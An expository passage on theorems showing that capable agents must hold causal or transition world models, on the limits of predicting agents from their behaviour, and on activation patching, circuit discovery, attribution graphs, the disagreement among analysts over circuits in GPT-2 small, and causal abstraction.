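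## Theorems on what a capable agent must know about its world

The evidence so far comes from tests of people, animals and networks. Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead proved what an agent must know to perform well on a wide range of tasks. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. The proofs rely on strong assumptions about the agent's performance, but none about its inner workings or training.

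### Adapting to change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and gets a payoff. Then something in its environment changes, and the agent learns what has changed but gets no chance to practise. A doctor is in this position after moving to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment.

"Robust agents learn causal world models" proves that if an agent still makes the best decision after every change in a large set, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph of everything that affects the payoff, along with all the probabilities. The set includes any change to a single variable, such as fixing it at one value, as long as the change doesn't depend on the values of other variables. It also includes random mixtures, where one change happens with probability q and another happens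 otherwise.

The proof relies mainly on the mixtures. In the earlier heart example, 20% of hearts fail, and 80% of failing hearts are enlarged, as are 5% of the others. A doctor sees the size of a patient's heart and decides whether to treat for heart failure, scoring 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. We know the scoring rule and want to find out what the doctor knows.

1. Say that a surgeon has given the patient a heart of normal size. As before, the probability of failure is 0.2 if failure causes enlargement and 0.05 if enlargement causes failure. The doctor shouldn't treat in either case, so this decision doesn't distinguish the graphs.
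2. Now say that this happened with probability q, and that otherwise someone gave the patient a normal-sized heart and made it fail. With the correct graph, the probability of failure is 0.2q + (1 − q).
3. Lower q from 1 until the doctor starts treating. This happens when the probability of failure reaches 0.5, which is at q = 0.625 with the correct graph and q = 0.526 with the mistaken one.
4. Repeat this with an enlarged heart in both cases. A doctor with the correct graph switches at 0.625 again, so there is no arrow from size to failure.
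5. To measure the other arrow, say that with probability q someone made the heart fail and left its size alone, and that otherwise the heart is healthy but a surgeon has enlarged it. The doctor sees an enlarged heart. The two explanations are equally likely when 0.8q = 1 − q, so the doctor switches at q = 0.556, and from this we can recover the 0.8.

In larger graphs, the proof starts with the variables that affect the payoff directly and works back through their causes.

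The theorem holds for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, for example when a variable changes how much the payoff varies but never its average, and so never changes the best decision. The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the probabilities, and that the decision not affect the variables that determine the payoff. The second requirement excludes most games and control tasks, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. They also show that an agent whose decisions are slightly worse than the best must have an approximately correct model, which may miss weak arrows and has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall.

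The theorem makes a strong assumption, and an agent that responds correctly to every intervention must clearly know something about interventions. It is less obvious that every probability in the graph, including those of variables the agent never observes, can be recovered from a series of yes-or-no decisions. The theorem also implies a limit on what an agent can learn from passive data. Both graphs of the heart fit the patients' records equally well, so a doctor would need experiments or some prior assumption about hearts, as well as the records, to cope with all these changes.

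### Pursuing long goals

A second theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. The agent is competent if, for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An optimal agent has a δ of 0, and an agent that may fail completely has a δ of 1.

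Suppose a pump is either stalled or running, and the agent can press a button or wait. Pressing the button starts a stalled pump with probability 0.7 and always stops a running one. Waiting changes nothing. To recover the 0.7 from the agent's choices, we offer it a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- Press first, then make ten attempts to start the stalled pump, of which *at most* k succeed.
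- Wait first, then make ten attempts, of which *more than* k succeed.

The first action only commits the agent to one option and doesn't count as an attempt. A perfect agent picks the likelier option:

| k | Chance of at most k starts | Chance of more than k starts | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Wait |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Wait |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Press |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Press |

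The agent switches at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7. For long goals, Richens and colleagues first subtract a half from the switching point, which makes little difference. The estimate is exact by luck, because a perfect agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, a switch at 70 would narrow this range to between 0.694 and 0.704.

An imperfect agent is harder to read. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose the worse option whenever it is at least half as likely as the better one. That is true at k = 6 and k = 7, so the agent might switch at 6, 7 or 8. In general, if p is the true probability, the error is at most

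√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten attempts make 21 sub-goals, one for the first action and two for each attempt. For the pump, the largest possible errors are:

| Attempts | Sub-goals (n) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Goals need to be about four times as long to halve the error. An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals with 2,001 sub-goals must know the probability quite accurately. It can be ignorant of rare events, though. If something happens once in a thousand tries, even a perfect agent is allowed an error after 1,000 attempts of about 0.001, which is as large as the probability itself.

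Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. They still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the predicted rate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

### Why one step is not enough

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only pursues goals for the next step. Suppose the pump is stalled. The agent should press the button if the goal is to have the pump running at the next step, and wait if the goal is to keep it stalled. Those are the best choices whether the button works 70% of the time or 7%, so the agent can act perfectly without knowing which. Richens and colleagues prove that such choices put no limits on what the probabilities could be. Longer goals are different because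 the agent has to compare the button's success rate with a number that we can vary.

The recovered model also contains less causal information than the first theorem guarantees. It gives the probability of the next state after each action, like the transition graphs in brain recordings. If a state consists of several variables, these probabilities generally don't determine how the variables affect each other at the same moment. A table of how patients change from day to day after each treatment might be the same whether heart failure enlarges the heart or an enlarged heart causes the failure. An agent can use the table to plan perfectly in the hospital it knows, but may go wrong when a surgeon changes the size of a heart directly. So adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

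### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 relax the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random. The probabilities can still be recovered, but only if δ is below 0.5, because an agent that always flips a coin between the two options has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices contain no information.

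Cifuentes also finds an easier set of goals, in which the agent chooses between starting the pump several times in a row and failing to start it once. With a success probability of 0.7, three starts in a row (0.343) are more likely than one failure (0.3), but four in a row (0.240) are not. From those two choices, we can infer that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72. For a perfect agent, the error in this method shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is faster than the general bound above.

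The same paper extends the theorem to agents that can't see the true state, including those that see nothing at all. Even a blind agent must know its world because the goals concern the true state and have no time limit, though Cifuentes admits this seems odd. A blind agent can press and wait at random until it has made ten attempts, so its only real decision is the first one, which requires knowing the 0.7. It may never find out whether it succeeded. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, a blind agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about its world.

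*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines success by what the agent observes, and requires the agent to do well only on average. The agent bets on whether a particular observation will follow a series of actions. If the true probability is 0.8, betting that it will follow wins 80% of the time and betting that it won't wins 20%, so the wrong bet loses three quarters of the achievable success. An agent that does well on average can't often make bets this bad.

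This has a consequence for memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent that remembers them as the same must bet the same way after both, and on average it loses 37.5% of the achievable success. A good agent must therefore remember them as different. The mice similarly had to remember which pattern they had seen before reaching a stretch of identical grey wall. Nayebi calls the result a selection theorem, because good performance selects for a particular internal structure.

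Simple bets don't reveal an agent's probabilities, since it should bet the same way at 0.7 and at 0.9. Nayebi instead offers the agent a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance to find where the agent switches. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect agent's choices give the probability to within 0.05.

Nayebi stresses that an agent only has to know what its tasks test, which is a useful warning against reading too much into "must". The paper also compares memory for changing conditions to emotions, but its proof requires only that the agent distinguish conditions in which the right bets differ.

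### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

In practice we usually have records of how a system behaved in one environment and want to know what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much we can predict from such records. They assume that the agent acts as if it has a causal model, chooses whatever does best according to that model, and is right about the effects of its decisions in the first environment.

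In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the old environment, 40% of patients have high blood pressure:

| | High blood pressure | Normal blood pressure | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do well on A | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| Do well on B | 100% | 33% | 60% |

Suppose the AI moves to a ward where a second drug gives everyone high blood pressure. The table makes B look like the better choice, but it only shows what happens to people whose blood pressure is high for the usual reasons. The other 60% might respond differently. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the table exactly. In one, 20% of the new patients do well on A and 80% on B; in the other, 80% do well on A and only 40% on B. We don't know which model the AI has, so we can't predict its choice.

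The records do limit how well A and B can work for the new patients. The 40% of patients who already had high blood pressure will respond as before. B works for all of that group, so it must work for at least 40% of the new patients. A works for half of the group, which is 20% of all patients, and might work for all of the other 60%, so it works for at most 80%. B could therefore be worse than A by up to 40 points, or better by up to 80. To be sure that the AI will choose B, we need B's minimum to be higher than A's maximum. With the same success rates among people with high blood pressure, that requires more than two thirds of the old patients to have had the condition. Behaviour in a new environment is more predictable when the old one already contained many similar cases.

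If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, no record of its past behaviour lets us rule out either treatment. Records from several environments narrow the range of choices it might make, as does knowing part of the causal graph. The range widens if the AI's beliefs are slightly wrong, or if it aims at something that only resembles health. If we know nothing about how its real aim relates to the payoff we measured, we can't infer anything about its future choices from its past behaviour.

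Questions about fairness and harm are harder still, because they are counterfactual. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the payoff would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour can never show that it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are nearly fair. Behaviour only partly constrains what the AI may believe about harm. It might believe that B harms nobody in the old environment, or that 20% of patients there do badly on B and would have done well on A. The same problem arose in Ted's asbestos case, where even a perfect trial left a range of answers.

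These limits are compatible with the earlier theorems. Richens and Everitt's result requires the agent's decisions under every change, whereas here we see its decisions under only one set of conditions.

### Does the agent really contain a model?

The main objection is that the theorems don't establish how an agent stores its knowledge, or whether anyone could find it by looking inside. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the conditions. We could recover the pump's 0.7 from that table even though the number appears nowhere in it, so it is generous to say that the agent "contains" a model of its world. Richens and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that the agent uses a model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows.

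They reply that the model can be recovered from behaviour without reading the agent's activations. The same procedure works on any agent that meets the conditions, including one whose activations are private. A probe has to be trained for each network, and it can be unclear whether the model was in the network or in the probe (a worry that also arises in matching networks to algorithms).

This is a good answer for someone who only wants to know what information the agent has, but it doesn't help Danks, whose theory is about the format in which people store knowledge. The procedure can also miss knowledge that a probe would find, for example in an agent that has an accurate map but plans badly.

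### How real systems compare

Real environments don't come with a list of states. Even the small experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 2,000 transition probabilities, and testing 100 values of k for each would take 200,000 questions. A cleverer search would need fewer questions, but still too many to use in a hospital.

No current system is competent at every long goal or after every possible change. The networks trained on Manhattan taxi rides, for example, couldn't handle detours, so the theorems give no reason to expect them to have an accurate map. Nayebi's result and the experiment by Richens and colleagues suggest that good average performance can be enough, provided the tasks cover whatever we want to recover.

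A less obvious assumption is that the agent can't learn as it goes. In the pump example, the result depends entirely on the first action, which the agent takes before it has ever tried the button. An agent that arrived knowing nothing, tried the button 50 times and then planned perfectly would fail these tests. Capable people often work this way, and the language models in the simulated greenhouses could run 15 experiments before recommending a repair. Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent with long goals will have to learn partly while it acts, no faster than its surroundings respond.

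## Interventions inside language models, and whether analysts agree on the result

The theorems about capable agents use only an agent's choices. To learn how a language model produces an answer, researchers have to look inside it, and their main method is to change some of its activations and observe the effect on the output. Each experiment is easy because they can set any activation to any value. Combining thousands of experiments into one account of how the model works is much harder, and two careful researchers may reach different accounts.

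### Patching one component at a time

Much of this research uses a small task called indirect object identification, which means working out who receives something. In an example from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango at a bar, and the text breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". A language model gives every possible next word a score, so we can measure how well it does by subtracting the score for "Kristi" from the score for "Juana".

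Activation patching finds the parts of the model that this difference depends on. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the text and record the difference. Say it is 3.
2. Change the text so that Juana gives the mango away. The right answer is now "Kristi", and the difference is −3. Save all the activations from this run.
3. Run the model on the original text again, but replace one component's activations with the saved ones. Everything after that component computes as usual.
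4. Record the new difference. If it is still 3, replacing the component had no effect. If it is 1, the replacement moved the output a third of the way from the first answer to the second.
5. Repeat this for the other components and for many other texts, and take averages.

The result depends on the second text. If the second text swaps the giver, both names still appear, so a component that only records which names appear will seem unimportant. If it has three unrelated names instead, the same component may seem essential.

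### From patches to a circuit

Attention heads are the components of a transformer that copy information from one word to another. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 144 of them in 12 layers. One head can affect another directly or through the heads in between, and patching a whole head mixes these effects. Researchers can separate the effects by patching a single connection, so that one later component receives the replaced activations and all the others receive the originals.

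To find a circuit, a researcher measures the effect of every connection, keeps those with the largest effects, removes the rest and checks that what remains can still do the task. Removing a component usually means replacing its activations with their average over many texts, because setting them to zero can disrupt later layers by giving them atypical inputs. Patching tens of thousands of connections one by one is slow, so current tools estimate the effects from how steeply the output changes with each activation.

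The best-known circuit predates most of these tools. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked backwards from GPT-2 small's output. They first looked for heads that affected the output directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads of seven types, and the core of the circuit does three things:

- Early on, some heads detect that a name has occurred before ("Kristi", in our example) and pass on its position.
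- Four later heads use this to stop the last group from copying the repeated name.
- The last group, the "name movers", copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested each of these roles separately. For example, when they fed a name's activations through a name mover, that name was among the five most likely next words over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The circuit also helped them find a weakness. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Juana had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from less than 1%.

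Removing all the name movers at once reduced the score difference by only 5%, because other heads that had previously done little took over the copying. An analyst who relied on that test alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested the whole circuit in more than one way. On average, the full model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The circuit on its own kept 87% of that difference. But a good circuit should also respond like the full model when both lose the same parts. It did so when they removed parts at random or a whole type of head at a time, but not when they searched for the parts whose removal would make the circuit and model differ most. In the worst case, the gap between the two was almost as large as the circuit's original score difference.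 The circuit also leaves out the layers between the attention heads, and the model can't do the task without those.

GPT-2 small is ancient by the standards of AI, but researchers still use it for this task, partly because it makes mistakes that they can study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy at about 80%. (Presumably some other word often scores higher than both names, since the model almost always prefers the right name to the wrong one.)

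### Attribution graphs

An attention head does many unrelated jobs, and so does a typical neuron. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic present a method that uses smaller and more meaningful parts. They train a second network to imitate the layers between a model's attention heads. This second network consists of "features", units that are inactive most of the time and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Replacing the original layers with these features gives a replacement model.

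The replacement for an 18-layer test model had the same most likely next word as the original on only 50% of prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or was very sure about. The researchers therefore add corrections when they study a particular prompt, so that the two outputs match exactly.

Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for that prompt. Its nodes include the active features, and the strength of an arrow is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight of the connection. If "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 2, and the contributions from all the arrows into "say Austin" add up to its total input. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Removing the unimportant nodes makes it about ten times smaller but loses about a fifth of the behaviour it accounts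 for. This still leaves hundreds of nodes, which they sort into groups by hand.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, identifies Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that the state is Texas, and the graph contains both routes. One goes from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The other goes straight from Dallas to Austin.

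This graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named the capital of another state. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the model only used the shortcut.

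This is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of what the model was doing. The method also takes as given which words each attention head copies from, so it doesn't explain why information came from one word and not another. For the mango text, an attribution graph could show that the model copied "Juana" to the output but not why it chose her over Kristi. The reason for that choice is most of what we want to know, and it is what the circuit in GPT-2 small mainly explains.

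There are also doubts about the features themselves. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment by Patrick Leask and colleagues with sparse autoencoders, a closely related way of finding features. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. The nodes available for a graph may therefore depend on a size the researcher happened to choose.

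### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk AI systems work, and a circuit is an obvious thing to include. But the circuit would be of little use if another competent analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would have reported a different one. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often that would happen for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification.

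Mahale varied seven choices an analyst makes when looking for a circuit: the method for finding important connections, what to replace the activations with, how to alter the text, the metric for judging the circuit, how strict to be about its size, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the plan before running the main analysis. One of the seven methods for finding connections crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279, no circuit was good enough by the chosen metric. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a simple program turned each circuit into a statement, such as "mostly in the early layers, and widely distributed".

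The program produced nine different statements. The most common, which accounted for 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is located in a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28%, was that it is located in a sparse circuit in the late layers.

To measure disagreement, Mahale calculated the probability F that two analyses picked at random give different statements. If n_c of the N analyses give statement c, then

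F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

For example, if three of five analysts say "early" and two say "late", F is 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. With nine possible statements, it can't go much above 0.89. The results were as follows:

| Analyses compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All 7,561 | 73% |
| Same method for finding connections | 70% |
| Same metric for judging the circuit | 59% |
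| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27% |
| Random circuits, under the same conditions as the row above | 38% |

Holding the metric fixed reduced disagreement more than holding any of the other six choices fixed, but most pairs still disagreed. Circuit size, which results from the analysis and is not set directly by the analyst, made a bigger difference. It ranged from 10 to 10,000 of a possible 32,491 connections. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs disagreed about which layers were responsible.

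The last two rows show that circuit discovery does better than chance, since its circuits agreed more than random ones of the same size. But the averages include the largest circuits, which had connections almost everywhere and so could give only one statement. Among circuits of up to 2,000 connections, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed, depending on size.

The circuits don't seem to be interchangeable. Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right, and two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, which is hardly more than we would expect if each got a random selection right. Agreement was also hardly above chance for large circuits that got 95% right. However, when Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the input texts and kept the task the same in 2026, they found something like different-looking circuits that do the same thing.

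The study is limited to one small model and one task. Mahale had planned to repeat it on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet done so. One of the four metrics also accounts for more than half of the 7,561 surviving analyses, because almost none of its analyses were rejected, while 78% were rejected for another metric. On the other hand, the software doesn't include every published method, and adding more could increase the disagreement.

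It's also debatable whether all the analyses were defensible. Each option came from published software, but analysts wouldn't necessarily defend every combination. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits got about half of the prompts right, which is about as good as picking one of the two names at random. A competent analyst would probably notice this and start again.

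Finally, Mahale is right that "early" and "late" contradict each other as official statements, but two analysts who gave those answers could each have found part of the same process. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found begins with heads that detect the repeated name and ends with name movers near the output. The 73% is therefore a good measure of how much a one-line statement depends on the analyst, but it probably exaggerates how much serious researchers would disagree after comparing their findings.

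### Why several circuits pass the same test

Some disagreement would remain even if every analyst were careful, because a network can contain several circuits that each do the whole task. Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has four units, and as usual any negative result becomes zero:

- U1 = A − B
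- U2 = B − A
- U3 = A + B
- U4 = A + B − 1

The network adds up U1 + U2 + U3 − 2 × U4 and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| A | B | U1 | U2 | U3 | U4 | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we keep only U1 and U2, the totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0, and every output is still right. Keeping only U3 and U4 gives the same totals. These two perfect circuits have no units in common and use different algorithms. The first checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A", while the second checks for "at least one" and then rules out "both". Six of the 15 possible sets of units pass the test.

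Even after we choose a circuit, we can interpret it in more than one way. U3 can be 0, 1 or 2. We could call it "on" when it is at least 1, meaning at least one input is 1, or only when it is 2, meaning both inputs are 1. Both interpretations fit the circuit with all four units, because U1 and U2 already determine the answer.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this exhaustively for a network trained on the same task, with two layers of three units. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. When they widened the layers from two units to five, the typical number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and they never found a network with only one. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one either. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of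 explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but still left far more than one.

These were toy networks, so we can infer little about language models from the numbers. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why, which seems fair given what Mahale found in GPT-2 small.

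A stricter test can easily break some of these ties. A researcher who thinks the four-unit network relies only on U1 and U2 can remove them. The network still gets everything right, so it must have another route, and the researcher should conclude that it uses both circuits. Wang and colleagues used a similar two-route example to explain why they compared their circuit with the full model after removing parts from both. Choosing between interpretations is harder. Méloux and colleagues also found ties when they began with an algorithm and searched for it in the network, a search that requires an alignment map.

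### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers could avoid some of these disputes by claiming less. Joshi and colleagues recommend that they decide which of Pearl's three levels their evidence belongs to and word their conclusions accordingly. For the mango text, this might look as follows:

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A head's activations predict who gets the mango | We can read the answer from this head |
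| Replacing those activations changes the output | Changing this head changes the answer on texts like these |
| We know what this text would have produced without the head, with everything else specified | The model needed this head to get this text right |

To call something *the* mechanism, a researcher would also have to rule out alternatives.

The four-unit network shows why patching in one direction isn't enough. When the inputs are 0 and 0, patching in the activations of U1 and U2 from the inputs 1 and 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, so these units are sufficient to produce a 1. In the reverse test, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the patched activations come from the inputs 0 and 0. The output doesn't change, because U3 keeps the total at 1, so U1 and U2 aren't necessary. Joshi and colleagues endorse testing in both directions for this reason.

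They seem too pessimistic about the third level, though. They say that counterfactual claims are mostly impossible to verify, but a neural network gives the same output every time it processes the same text. A researcher can therefore test whether replacing particular activations would have changed a particular answer by rerunning the text with those activations replaced. Claims about concepts, such as what the model would have said if it hadn't known who had the mango, are harder to verify because it isn't clear which activations to change and which to leave alone.

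Joshi and colleagues also checked how often published claims are worded too strongly. In a sample of 50 papers, about 54% of claims could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. For instance, researchers might write that a model "encodes" something when they had only shown that they could predict it from the activations. Excusing conventional phrases like "the circuit" lowers the figure to 47%. But a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, labelled the claims, and it flagged only 42% when it repeated the job with a fixed prompt. People checked just 43 of the 186 claims against the papers. The labelling also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues warn against using these figures as evidence that the findings are wrong.

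### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu want more than careful wording. In economics, they point out, a paper that claims a causal effect is expected to say what has to be true for the claim to follow from the data. They ask the same of anyone who makes causal claims about the inside of a network:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
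3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. For each important assumption, test it, show what happens if it is wrong, or say what evidence would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

They use the GPT-2 circuit as an example. The paper describing it would have had to state that the circuit includes every route by which the model does the task, that patching doesn't activate routes that are normally dormant, and that the score difference captures the behaviour properly. The second assumption is easy to overlook, but Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that it can fail, because patching can produce the expected change in behaviour through a part of the network that the behaviour doesn't normally depend on.

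This example is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues. They didn't list their assumptions, but they did test the first one and reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The evidence for a wider problem is also weaker than it looks. Lin and Liu found no section on assumptions in any of the ten papers they examined, or in a further 30. But for those 30, the people classifying the papers saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title, which wouldn't normally show whether a paper has such a section.

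The proposal is still a good one, since it takes little work and shows critics which assumptions to check. But authors might paste in the same paragraph every time, and stating assumptions doesn't show how much they matter. To measure that directly, Mahale proposes that researchers list the settings a competent analyst could defend, run them all, and report how many support the statement they want to file. The loosest standard Mahale considered would require support from 80% of the analyses, and the most popular statement for GPT-2 small had 41%. Such agreement wouldn't prove that a statement is true, because all the methods could share a mistake, but a lack of agreement is a good reason not to rely on the statement.

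### Is it enough that a method works?

Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose test tasks that stand in for what they care about and judge a method by how well it does on them. Under this approach, if a technique reliably finds a model's mistakes or stops it from misbehaving, it hardly matters whether its account of the model is the only possible one. Méloux and colleagues also take this view seriously, noting that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, so physicists don't have to choose between them.

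Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test is useful only if it carries over to other situations, and that it often doesn't. Edits to the facts stored in a model can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that work on one kind of text fail on another. Several accounts of a model may fit the test equally well but predict different behaviour in new situations, so analysts need to know which account is right to predict when a method will stop working.

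A pragmatist could reply that this is just an argument for better tests, and Joshi and colleagues accept that thorough testing solves part of the problem. But it's impossible to test every situation in advance, and the four-unit network shows how an explanation that works for prediction can fail as a guide to intervention. Either circuit predicts the network's output, but if someone trusts the first circuit because it passed every test of prediction, and removes U1 and U2 to stop the network from ever outputting 1, the output will not change.

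How much agreement between analysts matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer looking for bugs can try an explanation and discard it if it doesn't help, but a company that files one with a regulator can't do that. The company's explanation is useful only if other analysts would reach it too. Joshi and colleagues believe their approach can predict the conditions under which a method will fail, but they haven't yet tested it on previously unknown failures.

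## When an algorithm counts as a description of a neural network

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a task, but not what those parts compute. Causal abstraction tests whether a proposed algorithm describes that computation, by checking whether it predicts both the network's answers and what happens when someone changes the network's internal state partway through a computation.

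### The definition

We can treat the network, L, and the algorithm, H, as causal models. Comparing them requires two translations, τ and ω. τ turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

Now pick an intervention i. We can make it in the network, let the network run and translate the result. Or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. H is a causal abstraction of L if both routes always give the same answer:

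τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

"Always" here means for every intervention that ω can translate. Many interventions have no translation, such as those that change only some of the units that together represent one variable.

An alignment map supplies the translations. In the simplest version, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, and the map specifies which activations of that group correspond to each value of the variable. The groups can't overlap, but they don't have to include every unit.

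Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that several definitions in the literature are special cases of a single definition. They also propose a stricter version that requires each rule of the algorithm to correspond to a piece of the network, whereas the equation above only compares the results of interventions. They leave open how often real examples meet this standard.

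### A network small enough to check

In the hierarchical equality task, you see two pairs of objects and say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because both pairs match. It is also "yes" for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, because neither pair matches. If only one pair matches, the answer is "no". Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought in infants and animals.

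The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 is whether the first pair matches, B2 is whether the second pair matches, and the answer is "yes" if B1 and B2 are equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, built a network by hand that carries out this algorithm. Its inputs x1 to x4 are the four objects, here coded as 0 or 1. As usual, negative results become zero. The first layer has four units:

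- U1 = x1 − x2
- U2 = x2 − x1
- U3 = x3 − x4
- U4 = x4 − x3

Write p for U1 + U2, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and q for U3 + U4, which does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes V1 = p − q, V2 = q − p, V3 = p and V4 = q. The output is

Y = V1 + V2 − 0.99 × V3 − 0.99 × V4

and the answer is "yes" if Y is 0 and "no" if it is positive. Three inputs give the following:

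| Input | U1 to U4 | V1 to V4 | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98, so 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |

(With inputs of 0 and 1, V1 and V2 would be enough. The subtraction helps when the objects have other numbers as codes, since two mismatched pairs can then differ by different amounts.)

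The alignment map assigns U1 and U2 to B1, and U3 and U4 to B2. A pair matches if the two units in its group are equal. The map ignores the second layer. Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that any constructive alignment can be broken down into these three steps: ignore some units, merge others into groups, and merge the activations of each group into a few values.

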